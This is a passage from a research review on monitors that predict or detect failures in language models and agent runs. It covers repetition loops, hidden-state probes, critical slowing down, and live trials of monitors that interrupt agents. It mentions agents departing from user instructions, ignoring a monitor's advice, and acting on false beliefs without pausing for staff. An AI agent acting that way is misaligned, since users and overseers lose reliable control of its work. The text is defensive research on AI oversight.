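| Probe with additional trained layers | 72% | 58% | 39% |

The probes gave early warning for Apertus and Llama. With the simpler probe, the median first alarm came 172 tokens before the onset for Apertus and 137 tokens before it for Llama. For Mistral, it came 108 tokens after the onset, so the probe mainly detected loops that had already started. In 1,000 answers with 50 loops, the Apertus probe would give about 33 early warnings and 53 false alarms. This ratio is much better than the cumulative-sum predictor's, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

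Counting repeated text warned of about three times as many loops as random alarms did, although De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained method warns much more often than random alarms. Their conclusion holds for entropy, but they compared only loops that a monitor had flagged, and the random alarms flagged only about a third of the loops. For Mistral, counting repetitions nearly matched the simpler probe without needing access to the model's internals. Most of its alarms still came after the loop had started, and it probably works by picking out answers that were repetitive from the beginning.

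The probes may also partly measure answer length. They flagged more tokens in healthy answers as those answers grew longer, and in Apertus and Llama the loops usually started after a healthy answer would have ended. A monitor whose score simply rose with every token would therefore correctly flag some of the loops.

On programming and medical prompts, which the probes were not trained on, the simpler probe gave early warning of only about 20% of loops for Llama and 12% for Mistral. False alarms fell below 1%, so the threshold may have been too strict for these prompts. The probe still caught almost every loop after it had started, so recognizing loops carried over to new kinds of task much better than predicting them did. De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested whether acting on a warning prevents the loop.

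### What other signals read, and when they change

| Signal | What it reads | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | Token probabilities | Usually after the loop has begun |
| Attention shares | Weight on the prompt and on recent output | Before the first recorded repetition, on average |
| Word Salad Chopper | Hidden state at the end of each chunk of reasoning | After the loop has begun |
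| Persona projection | Average hidden state of a reply | Between replies |
| Tipping formula | Hidden states of the conversation and of sample phrases | Before the shift, in theory |

Entropy detects a loop late because it falls only once the model can copy the loop's previous cycle. In tests by De Negri and colleagues, the median entropy alarm came about 500 to 960 tokens after the onset. Entropy also can't detect every kind of degeneration. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), which treats degeneration as a sudden collapse into a simpler pattern of states, lists entropy as unable to detect incoherent text.

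A model's attention may shift before it starts to loop. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) tracked how models divide their attention between the prompt and their own output. In runs that later looped, attention looked much as it did in normal runs at first, then shifted steadily toward recent text. The average run crossed moderate alarm thresholds before the first recorded repetition, though many individual runs may have crossed them late or not at all. The researchers induced the loops with adversarial prompts or problems that lacked a necessary premise, so the signal may reflect the unusual prompt as well as the approaching loop.

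*Word Salad Chopper* (2025) presents its method as a detector. A probe reads the model's hidden state at the blank line that ends each chunk of reasoning. It recognized repetitive chunks with about 90% to 94% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. After two consecutive flagged long chunks, or five short ones, the program cuts off the text and has the model continue from there. This can save a lot of computation, because repetitive text took up more than 55% of the tokens when models answered a set of hard science questions. The experiment shows only that a classifier can tell the hidden states of repetitive chunks from those of other chunks, although the paper calls the models "self-aware" of their loops.

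Some monitors combine several signals. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define a Fatigue Index between 0 and 1:

$$FI_t=0.40\,\phi_A(A_t)+0.25\,\phi_D(D_t)+0.35\,\phi_E(E_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the attention paid to the start of the prompt, $D_t$ is the distance between the current hidden state and the one at the end of the prompt, and $E_t$ is the next-token entropy. The functions $\phi$ put all three on a common scale, where less attention, greater distance and unusual entropy indicate more fatigue. Marwah and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 for predicting worse task performance and a correlation of 0.94 with repetition.

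Neither figure measures lead time, and the index can be high without any shift. Marwah and colleagues note that drift grows slowly even in stable runs. In their test with 1,446 tokens of context, attention to the prompt was near zero throughout, so the attention term would have been high from the first word of the answer. Low entropy is a symptom of repetition, so an index that includes it should correlate with repetition even if it gives no advance warning.

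Projections onto a persona direction, such as the Assistant Axis, could warn of harmful answers. In the role tests by Lu and colleagues, a reply's position along the axis only weakly predicted harm in the next reply. They did not measure how many harmless role-plays an alarm based on this signal would interrupt.

Johnson and Huo propose that a monitor recalculate their tipping formula after every turn to give a real-time warning. Because the formula needs sample phrases of good and bad content, the developer must know in advance what kind of failure to look for. For a medical assistant, Johnson and Huo suggest taking the good content from clinical guidelines and the bad from documented misdiagnoses. But a developer would be unlikely to prepare phrases for a failure such as a shopkeeping model deciding that its business no longer physically exists. Johnson and Huo also tested the formula mostly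 on answers that were bad from the start, and they give no false positive rate for long conversations in which nothing goes wrong.

### Predicting that a run will fail, and when

Hidden states often contain information about failure before a model has written anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), probes that read only the prompt's hidden states predicted whether a model would refuse, comply with a jailbreak or break a required format. Longer outputs were harder to predict. Similarly, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a probe predicted gpt-oss-20b's success with an AUC of 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.64 when it reasoned at length.

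A signal that exists before the first token can't show when a run's behavior will shift, and it may just measure the difficulty of the task. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has the same problem. Its probe predicted failure from the hidden state after the first reasoning step with an AUC of 0.787, 98% of the AUC from the full reasoning. A simpler interpretation is that the probe detects hard problems, though the paper says that the model "knows" from the first step whether it will succeed. In a larger model from the same family, the gap between the scores of successful and failed runs grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the reasoning went on, which fits better with something going wrong during the reasoning.

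For agents, the signal can also develop during the run. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained probes to predict failure after each round, so that developers could stop hopeless runs early. In a simulated online shop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B had an AUC of 0.59 after the first round, 0.90 after the third and more than 0.92 later. In a text game about crafting objects, the AUC for the same model was already 0.81 after the first round. The best time to decide differs between tasks and models. A rising AUC doesn't show that each failing run changed at a particular moment, because later rounds could also give the probe more evidence about a run that was never going to succeed.

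Researchers can more easily rule out task difficulty as an explanation for a probe's accuracy if they test the probe only on tasks that were not in its training data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) splits its data this way and compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. Researchers can also compare failed and successful runs of the same task, since the difficulty is then identical.

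Subhnil and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether hidden states reveal when a solution fails. They used the points of no return they had found by resampling, where a wrong solution loses its last real chance of success. Their main probe predicted wrong final answers with an AUC of 0.81 for both Qwen3 models. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states therefore improved the AUC, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

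The probe was worst at detecting failures in solutions that had passed a point of no return. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave the answer at least an even chance of being right in 81% of these solutions, compared with 47% of the near misses, where the model could have recovered until the end. Perhaps a model that has settled on a wrong approach produces the same confident hidden states as one that has settled on a right approach. Another probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, did worse on the near misses, so which failures are harder to detect depends on how the probe is trained as well as on the model.

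Subhnil and colleagues tested whether their probes could locate the point of no return better than a rule that picks a late step based only on the solution's length. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five such probes beat it, but under only one of two training settings. The one kind of probe they tested on the larger model did worse than the rule every time.

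Points of no return are hard to predict partly because they are defined by whether the model recovers later, which can't be determined from the text so far. A fairer goal would be to estimate the current chance of success and raise an alarm when it drops. For the larger model, the main probe's estimate fell at the point of no return, even compared with other steps at a similar depth. There was no such difference for the smaller model.

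Song and Cai propose a more concrete early signal, errors in an agent's written record of the world, but a monitor can rarely check for such errors outside a simulation.

### Critical slowing down

All these methods need examples of the failure, or at least a decision about what to look for. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied a more general warning sign that needs neither. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which is called critical slowing down.

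Let $x$ be the distance of a system from its normal state, and suppose it returns at a recovery rate $k$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-k\,x,\qquad x(t)=x(0)\,e^{-kt}$$

If small random disturbances of strength $\sigma$ keep arriving, the variance of $x$ and the correlation between values a time $\tau$ apart are

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2k},\qquad \rho(\tau)=e^{-k\tau}$$

as *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) sets out. When $k$ approaches zero, disturbances pile up before the system can recover from them. The variance grows without limit, and each value looks more and more like the one before. With $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=1$:

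| Recovery rate | Time to lose half of a disturbance | Variance | Correlation with the previous value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

In a language model, the disturbance might be an odd sentence or a small mistake. If the model normally returned to its topic within one sentence but later needed five, and then twenty, this would suggest its normal behavior was becoming unstable. A monitor could look for this slower recovery without knowing whether the model was about to loop, change persona or lose track of its task.

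No study appears to have tested directly whether a language model slows down in this way before a shift within a single generation. The closest work measures something else:

- Nakaishi and colleagues found slowing near the critical sampling temperature. It took longer there for the mix of word types in the text to settle, and this effect first appeared after roughly 100 steps of training. Both the temperature and the model stay fixed within any one text.
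- *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) looked for slowing in online discussions between people, some of which broke down into hostility. Trends in variance differed between hostile and civil discussions, but the differences were small, and variance tended to fall toward the end in both groups.
- *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) inserted foreign text into loops where a model keeps processing its own output, and checked whether the output stayed changed. This measures how easily a loop is displaced, but not whether recovery slows before a spontaneous shift.

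Researchers could adapt the method of inserting text to run a direct test. They would insert the same small disturbance at many points in each run, measure how long the model takes to recover, and compare recovery times between runs that later shift and runs that don't.

### Why slowing may not give a warning

The warning applies only if the normal state gradually loses its stability, and many abrupt changes happen in other ways. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that tip because of random noise, a single large shock, or conditions that change too fast for them to follow. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) explains that noise can push a system out of a state that is still stable, so the usual indicators may show nothing beforehand.

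Some of the clearest shifts in language models look like these exceptions. At a forking token, one random draw can change the likely outcome, much as noise can push a system into another state. A user's instruction to play a criminal acts as a shock. Even Johnson and Huo's tipping point need not show slowing. In the worked example of their formula, the model writes the same good token at every step until the flip, so its output has no fluctuations to measure.

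The number of dimensions is another obstacle. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyze a system that is losing stability in one direction, while the observer measures a mixture of that direction and a stable one. In the most studied kind of tipping point, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance $d$ to the tipping point, so the measured variance has the form

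$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{a}{\sqrt d}+c$$

where $c$ comes from the stable direction. Suppose that an alarm sounds when the variance has risen by 50%. If $c$ is zero, it sounds with 44% of the original distance left. If the stable direction supplies 99% of the variance at the start, the unstable part has to grow 51-fold, and the alarm sounds with only 0.04% of the distance left.

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows which of them would lose stability before a given shift. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also argues that a single hidden state doesn't capture a model's condition. Distances between single hidden states were noisy and matched differences in meaning poorly, while measures that covered a stretch of text did better. But averaging over a longer stretch makes it harder to tell when a sudden change happened.

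Ordinary changes in the text can cause false alarms. Boettner and Boers (2022) point out in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise* that the standard indicators assume disturbances are independent from one moment to the next. Words in a text are not independent, and neither are the hidden states. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found correlations between activations at different positions even in an untrained transformer, because attention averages over earlier text that the positions share. Training removed most of this effect, but some layers still had correlations across several tokens. A model that moves from an essay to a table could therefore show a rise in correlation without becoming less stable.

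*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that variance can mislead too, because steadily growing noise makes it rise even when no tipping point is near. Masuda therefore checks whether the variance accelerates in the way theory predicts or rises in a straight line. This method detected the approaching tipping point in all 100 simulations of a simple system, though its estimates of the location varied. Each simulation supplied 100 measurements at each of up to 50 settings, but a single generation has only one token at each position, and its conditions change with every token.

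Real warning signals can also be too weak to use. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied honey bee colonies, some of which later collapsed. Mathematical models of the colonies predicted critical slowing down, and the temperature records showed the expected trends. But similar trends appeared in colonies that survived, and a fall in average temperature predicted collapse slightly better.

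## Trials of monitors for long agent runs

A warning helps only if acting on it leads to a better result than leaving the agent alone. Several groups have tested monitors that assess an agent's run at each step, using only the steps so far, and a few have let the monitor interrupt a live agent. Their results show that a monitor with excellent prediction scores can make an agent much less successful.

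### What the monitors read and learn from

*Doomed from the Start* tested its probes on three small open models in the simulated shop and the crafting game. The probes take the hidden state at the end of each action as input and are trained on whether earlier runs succeeded. After each of the first six rounds, the program stops the run if the probe's score is above a threshold. The researchers chose thresholds that should let 90% of successful runs finish. On recorded runs, this saved 25% to 60% of the tokens, depending on the model and the task. With a stricter target of 97%, it saved 7% to 32%.

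The lost successes offset part of the token savings. In the best case, the agent uses 40% of the tokens and keeps 90% of its successes, so it uses 44% as many tokens per success as before. In the weakest case, it uses 84% as many tokens per success.

The monitors in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) use only the text, the tool calls and their results, all of which an outside observer can see. Their training labels also come from final outcomes. For a run that ends at step $T$, the label at step $t$ is "failure" if the run fails and $T-t\le H$, where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps ahead that the monitor predicts. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained separate monitors for several horizons on recorded runs from four benchmarks, and aimed to flag at most 10% of successful runs.

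| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 70% | 10% | 56% |
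| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 62% |

The lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero. WebArena runs average nine steps, so many of the three-step monitor's alarms there probably came just before the end. The unlimited monitors warn much earlier, but they predict only that a run will fail, not when. Huang and colleagues did not let any of these monitors intervene in a run.

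Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on healthy runs alone. A small network predicts features of the next step, such as its wording, the tool used and the response time. The monitor keeps a cumulative sum of the prediction errors, much like the loop predictor. To test it, Dubey planted failures in runs by small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops and 17% to 100% of cascades of tool errors, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. In simulated data, its average lead was 4.6 steps.

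The monitor did much worse on failures that arose naturally. Of 30 runs at a high temperature, 11 failed, and it ranked failed and healthy runs no better than chance.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Good scores for predicting failure may mostly reflect the difficulty of the tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in a run and scores it only by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, because it gives every run the same score.

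The paper then compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Early in a run, existing monitors, including probes on hidden states, had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. With a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only once this within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to use tokens on worked better.

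This affects how we should read the other two studies. All of *PrefixGuard*'s test tasks also appear in its training data, so its monitors could have learned which tasks and agents usually fail. *Doomed from the Start* kept training and test tasks separate, but a probe can still recognize that an unfamiliar task is hard. Giving up on hard tasks saves tokens, but difficulty is a poor reason to restart a run, because the next attempt will face the same task.

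### How many alarms are right

The value of an alarm also depends on how common failure is. If a share $p$ of runs fail, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of them and flags a share $f$ of the healthy ones, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}$$

About three in five alarms from the best loop predictor (first row below) are correct if 37% of runs fail, compared with one in eight if 5% fail.

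| Failed runs caught | Healthy runs flagged | Alarms right if 5% fail | Alarms right if 37% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 28% | 13% | 61% |
| 54% | 17% | 14% | 65% |
| 96% | 10% | 34% | 85% |
| 76% | 1% | 80% | 98% |

The second row shows Dubey's monitor on a set of ordinary runs, and the third is close to the three-step monitor on TerminalBench. The last row shows that when failures are rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching more failures. This problem is hard to see on many benchmarks because agents fail most of the tasks. On WebArena, 78% of the runs failed, so even a mediocre monitor would usually be right.

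### Repeated checks on one run

A monitor that checks a run many times has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check on a healthy run has a chance $a$ of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in $k$ checks is

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

With $a=1\%$, this is 63% after 100 checks. But checks on the same run are not independent, because each check reads mostly the same text as the previous one. A healthy run that looks odd at step 20 will often still look odd at step 21.

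Suppose 5% of healthy runs are odd in this way and have a 20% chance of a false alarm at every check, while the others never raise one. The average rate per check is still 1%, but the total comes out very differently:

| Checks | Healthy runs with a false alarm, if checks are independent | If 5% of runs cause all the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
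| 100 | 63% | 5% |

Developers therefore can't work out from the false-alarm rate per check how many healthy runs the monitor will interrupt, and have to measure that on whole runs. Huang and colleagues take the highest score from each successful run in a separate set and put the threshold above about 90% of these maxima. If a new healthy run comes from the same mix of runs, it then has at most a 10% chance of an alarm, however strongly its checks depend on one another. This limit holds on average over many possible sets of runs used to choose the threshold. On τ²-Bench, the actual rate was 11% to 13%. Developers would also need to recalculate the threshold for longer runs, which offer more chances for a high score.

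*Doomed from the Start* sets a separate threshold for each round, then searches for the combination that saves the most tokens while letting enough successful runs continue through all six rounds. Low false-alarm rates are hard to achieve and take many runs to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor lets 99% of successful runs continue requires at least 299 successful runs in which it raises no alarm.

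### Matching the monitor to the failure

Sudden failures leave little time to gather evidence. Dubey applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, a public collection of agent runs, where 61% of the failures ended within three steps of their onset. The monitor had an AUC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of the failures, no better than random alarms. It caught about half of the failures that continued for at least nine steps after onset and none that lasted three or fewer. If a monitor checked only every five steps, many runs with sudden failures would end before the next check. Catching these failures therefore requires checking at every step, so each check must use little compute. Dubey's check takes less than a millisecond, while asking a second language model takes a full model call.

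Slow drift is hard to detect for a different reason. A monitor that predicts each step from the previous ones treats a small change as normal, then predicts the next step from the changed text. If an agent moves one unit further from its task at each step, and ordinary steps vary by five units, no single step stands out, but after 50 steps the agent is 50 units away. Dubey's monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of five sets of runs, but no monitor of this type detected slow drift.

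The remedy is to compare each step with something fixed, such as the user's original request or a record of healthy runs. Activation capping does this inside the model by keeping activations linked to its persona above a fixed minimum. But a fixed reference can cause false alarms when the user changes the task or the developer changes the system. When Dubey set up the monitor on one model and used it on another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and its AUC fell to 0.53. Setting it up again on the new model raised the AUC to 0.89.

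A hidden false belief may produce no unusual behavior. The office agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner's reply could have learned from the chat log that its message had gone to someone else. Wang and colleagues had Claude assess which safeguards could have caught the errors in their 95 failed runs. Checking the agent's beliefs against its environment could have caught 43% of them, and an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74%. These estimates come from recorded runs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the safeguards in place.

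Dubey tested simple checks on tasks where the agent had to look up figures and report a total. One check recalculates the total from the results the tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every required tool call. On new tasks, the two together caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs failed, only about half of the alarms would be correct. The checks also only work on tasks whose result a program can recalculate, and they can't detect when a tool returns a plausible but wrong number.

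### Interrupting the agent

The clearest evidence that intervention can backfire comes from Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model, called a critic, on 7,636 steps labeled by whether the run succeeded. It had an AUC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. They tested both responses with two versions of the critic's probabilities. This table shows the success rate without the critic and the best of the four results with it:

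| Agent | Question answering (HotPotQA) | General assistance (GAIA) | Household tasks (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Nearly all the harm on HotPotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded at once. After a single rollback, an agent often gave up a correct answer and started searching, which set off more alarms. Interrupting Qwen at random steps, at the same rate as the critic, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. The critic's timing was therefore hardly better than random, as we would expect if its high AUC came mostly from recognizing hard tasks.

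Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot test before deployment. If a share $p$ of runs fail without the critic, $r$ is the share of those that succeed with it, and $d$ is the share of successful runs that fail with it, then success changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

which is positive when $p>d/(r+d)$. In their pilot on household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so the critic should help if more than 82% of runs fail. About 89% did.

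But $r$ and $d$ also partly reflect chance, because an agent that attempts the same task twice will sometimes succeed once and fail once even without a critic. For an intervention that does nothing, $d/(r+d)$ equals the agent's failure rate. The 12% recovery rate in the pilot was barely higher than the agent's ordinary success rate of 10.7%. The pilot can show whether success rose on those tasks, but its 82% threshold doesn't apply to easier ones. The gain for Qwen on the full set of household tasks is also uncertain, because it was the best of four variants and its p-value of 0.014 is not significant at the 5% level after correcting for that.

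Dubey controlled for luck and got a much better result. When the automatic checks found a mistake, the program returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and tried one of several responses. The test covered 55 failed runs, with three repeats of each response:

| Response after going back | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Try again with no message | 16% |
| Tell the agent to use its calculator | 28% |
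| Tell it to check its work | 36% |
| Tell it what the check found, with the figures | 36% |
| Tell it which check failed, without figures | 45% |

Naming the failed check raised success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. Retrying without a message would have raised it to about 60%. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the best response was significantly better than retrying without a message. Judging by the counts, these were probably the same runs Dubey had studied when writing the checks, which would bias the detection results upward but would not bias the comparison between responses.

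Dubey's checks differ from the critic mainly in that they flagged no correct runs, so they didn't disrupt any. The most useful checks also act only after the agent has stated an answer, so they repair mistakes the agent has already made and don't depend on an early warning.

In a separate live test of the behavioral monitor, retrying fixed four of five abrupt goal changes but none of the loops or cascades of tool errors, because the broken tool returned the same bad result again. Stopping the run still helped in those cases, since looping runs ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

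### Advice in a working product

The largest live trial took place at Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the company's coding agents. At fixed intervals, a language model reads the run so far and looks for loops, repeated tool errors and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds one, it adds advice that the user doesn't see to the agent's context. The agent keeps working during these checks, so the monitor doesn't slow it down.

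In a 15-day experiment that randomly split traffic in half, the monitor reduced tokens per session by 5.3% and engineer interventions by 4.2%. The tool call failure rate fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These are small but real benefits in ordinary use. The study doesn't report whether the agents completed more tasks.

The paper's headline figure, that agents recovered from 91% of problems after a single piece of advice, has no comparison group, and agents often recover without help. A separate test is a better guide because it compared runs in which the monitor gave advice with runs in which it only watched. The monitor found problems in 15.1% of its checks with advice and 18.6% without, a reduction of about a fifth. The significance test for this difference overstates the certainty because it treats roughly 8,000 checks from 1,470 runs as independent.

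The advice sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered. Some agents, when advised that they had departed from their instructions, stopped to ask the user, who then had more work to do. In 37% of the unrecovered runs that the researchers examined by hand, the agent had ignored the advice.

### Fresh starts, sampling and people

Restarting an agent with a short summary removes the text that may be keeping a failure going. Şenol's and Zhao's models did better with fresh context of this kind, but the researchers had supplied the correct state. An agent's own summary can preserve the error and omit the evidence against it, as happened during Gemini's Pokémon run.

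Notes have a similar weakness. Khanal and colleagues found that letting agents keep notes didn't help any of their ten models on long tasks and made some perform worse. The study didn't test notes as a way to recover from an alarm, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

Restoring an earlier state has the same limit when the error is in the plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it. Restarting would be safer if the agent reread the user's request and the current files or records instead of relying on its own account of them.

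Changing the sampling mainly helps with loops, and the LoopBench tests that showed this kept the temperature fixed throughout each run. None of these agent trials raised the temperature in response to an alarm. Doing so could also make the monitor less reliable, because Dubey found that its record of healthy behavior has to come from runs at the same temperature as the run being monitored.

A person can notice problems that no check covers, but people's time is limited. If 5% of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor as accurate as Dubey's would send about 190 runs for review, and only 27 of them would be failures. The agent should also pause while it waits for a reviewer, unlike the Andon Labs agent, which wrote about a payment apocalypse until staff replied. None of these trials measured how well people handle alarms.

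### Who can use which signals

Anyone who runs a model themselves, whether it is their own or an open one, can monitor its hidden states. Users of closed models such as Claude and GPT normally see only the text, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes token probabilities. Some providers also hide part of the model's reasoning.

Hidden states seem to carry information that outside signals lack. With a target of keeping 95% of successful runs, the probes in *Doomed from the Start* saved 42% of the tokens for one model in the simulated shop, while a monitor based on outside signals saved 10%. For another model in the crafting game, the figures were 42% and 25%. The outside monitor used only a few simple measures, such as token count and earlier error messages, so a richer one like *PrefixGuard* might narrow the gap.

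Losing access to token probabilities matters less, since removing them from Dubey's monitor left its AUC unchanged. The checks that worked best in Dubey's trial need only the tool results and the agent's answer, which outside users already have.
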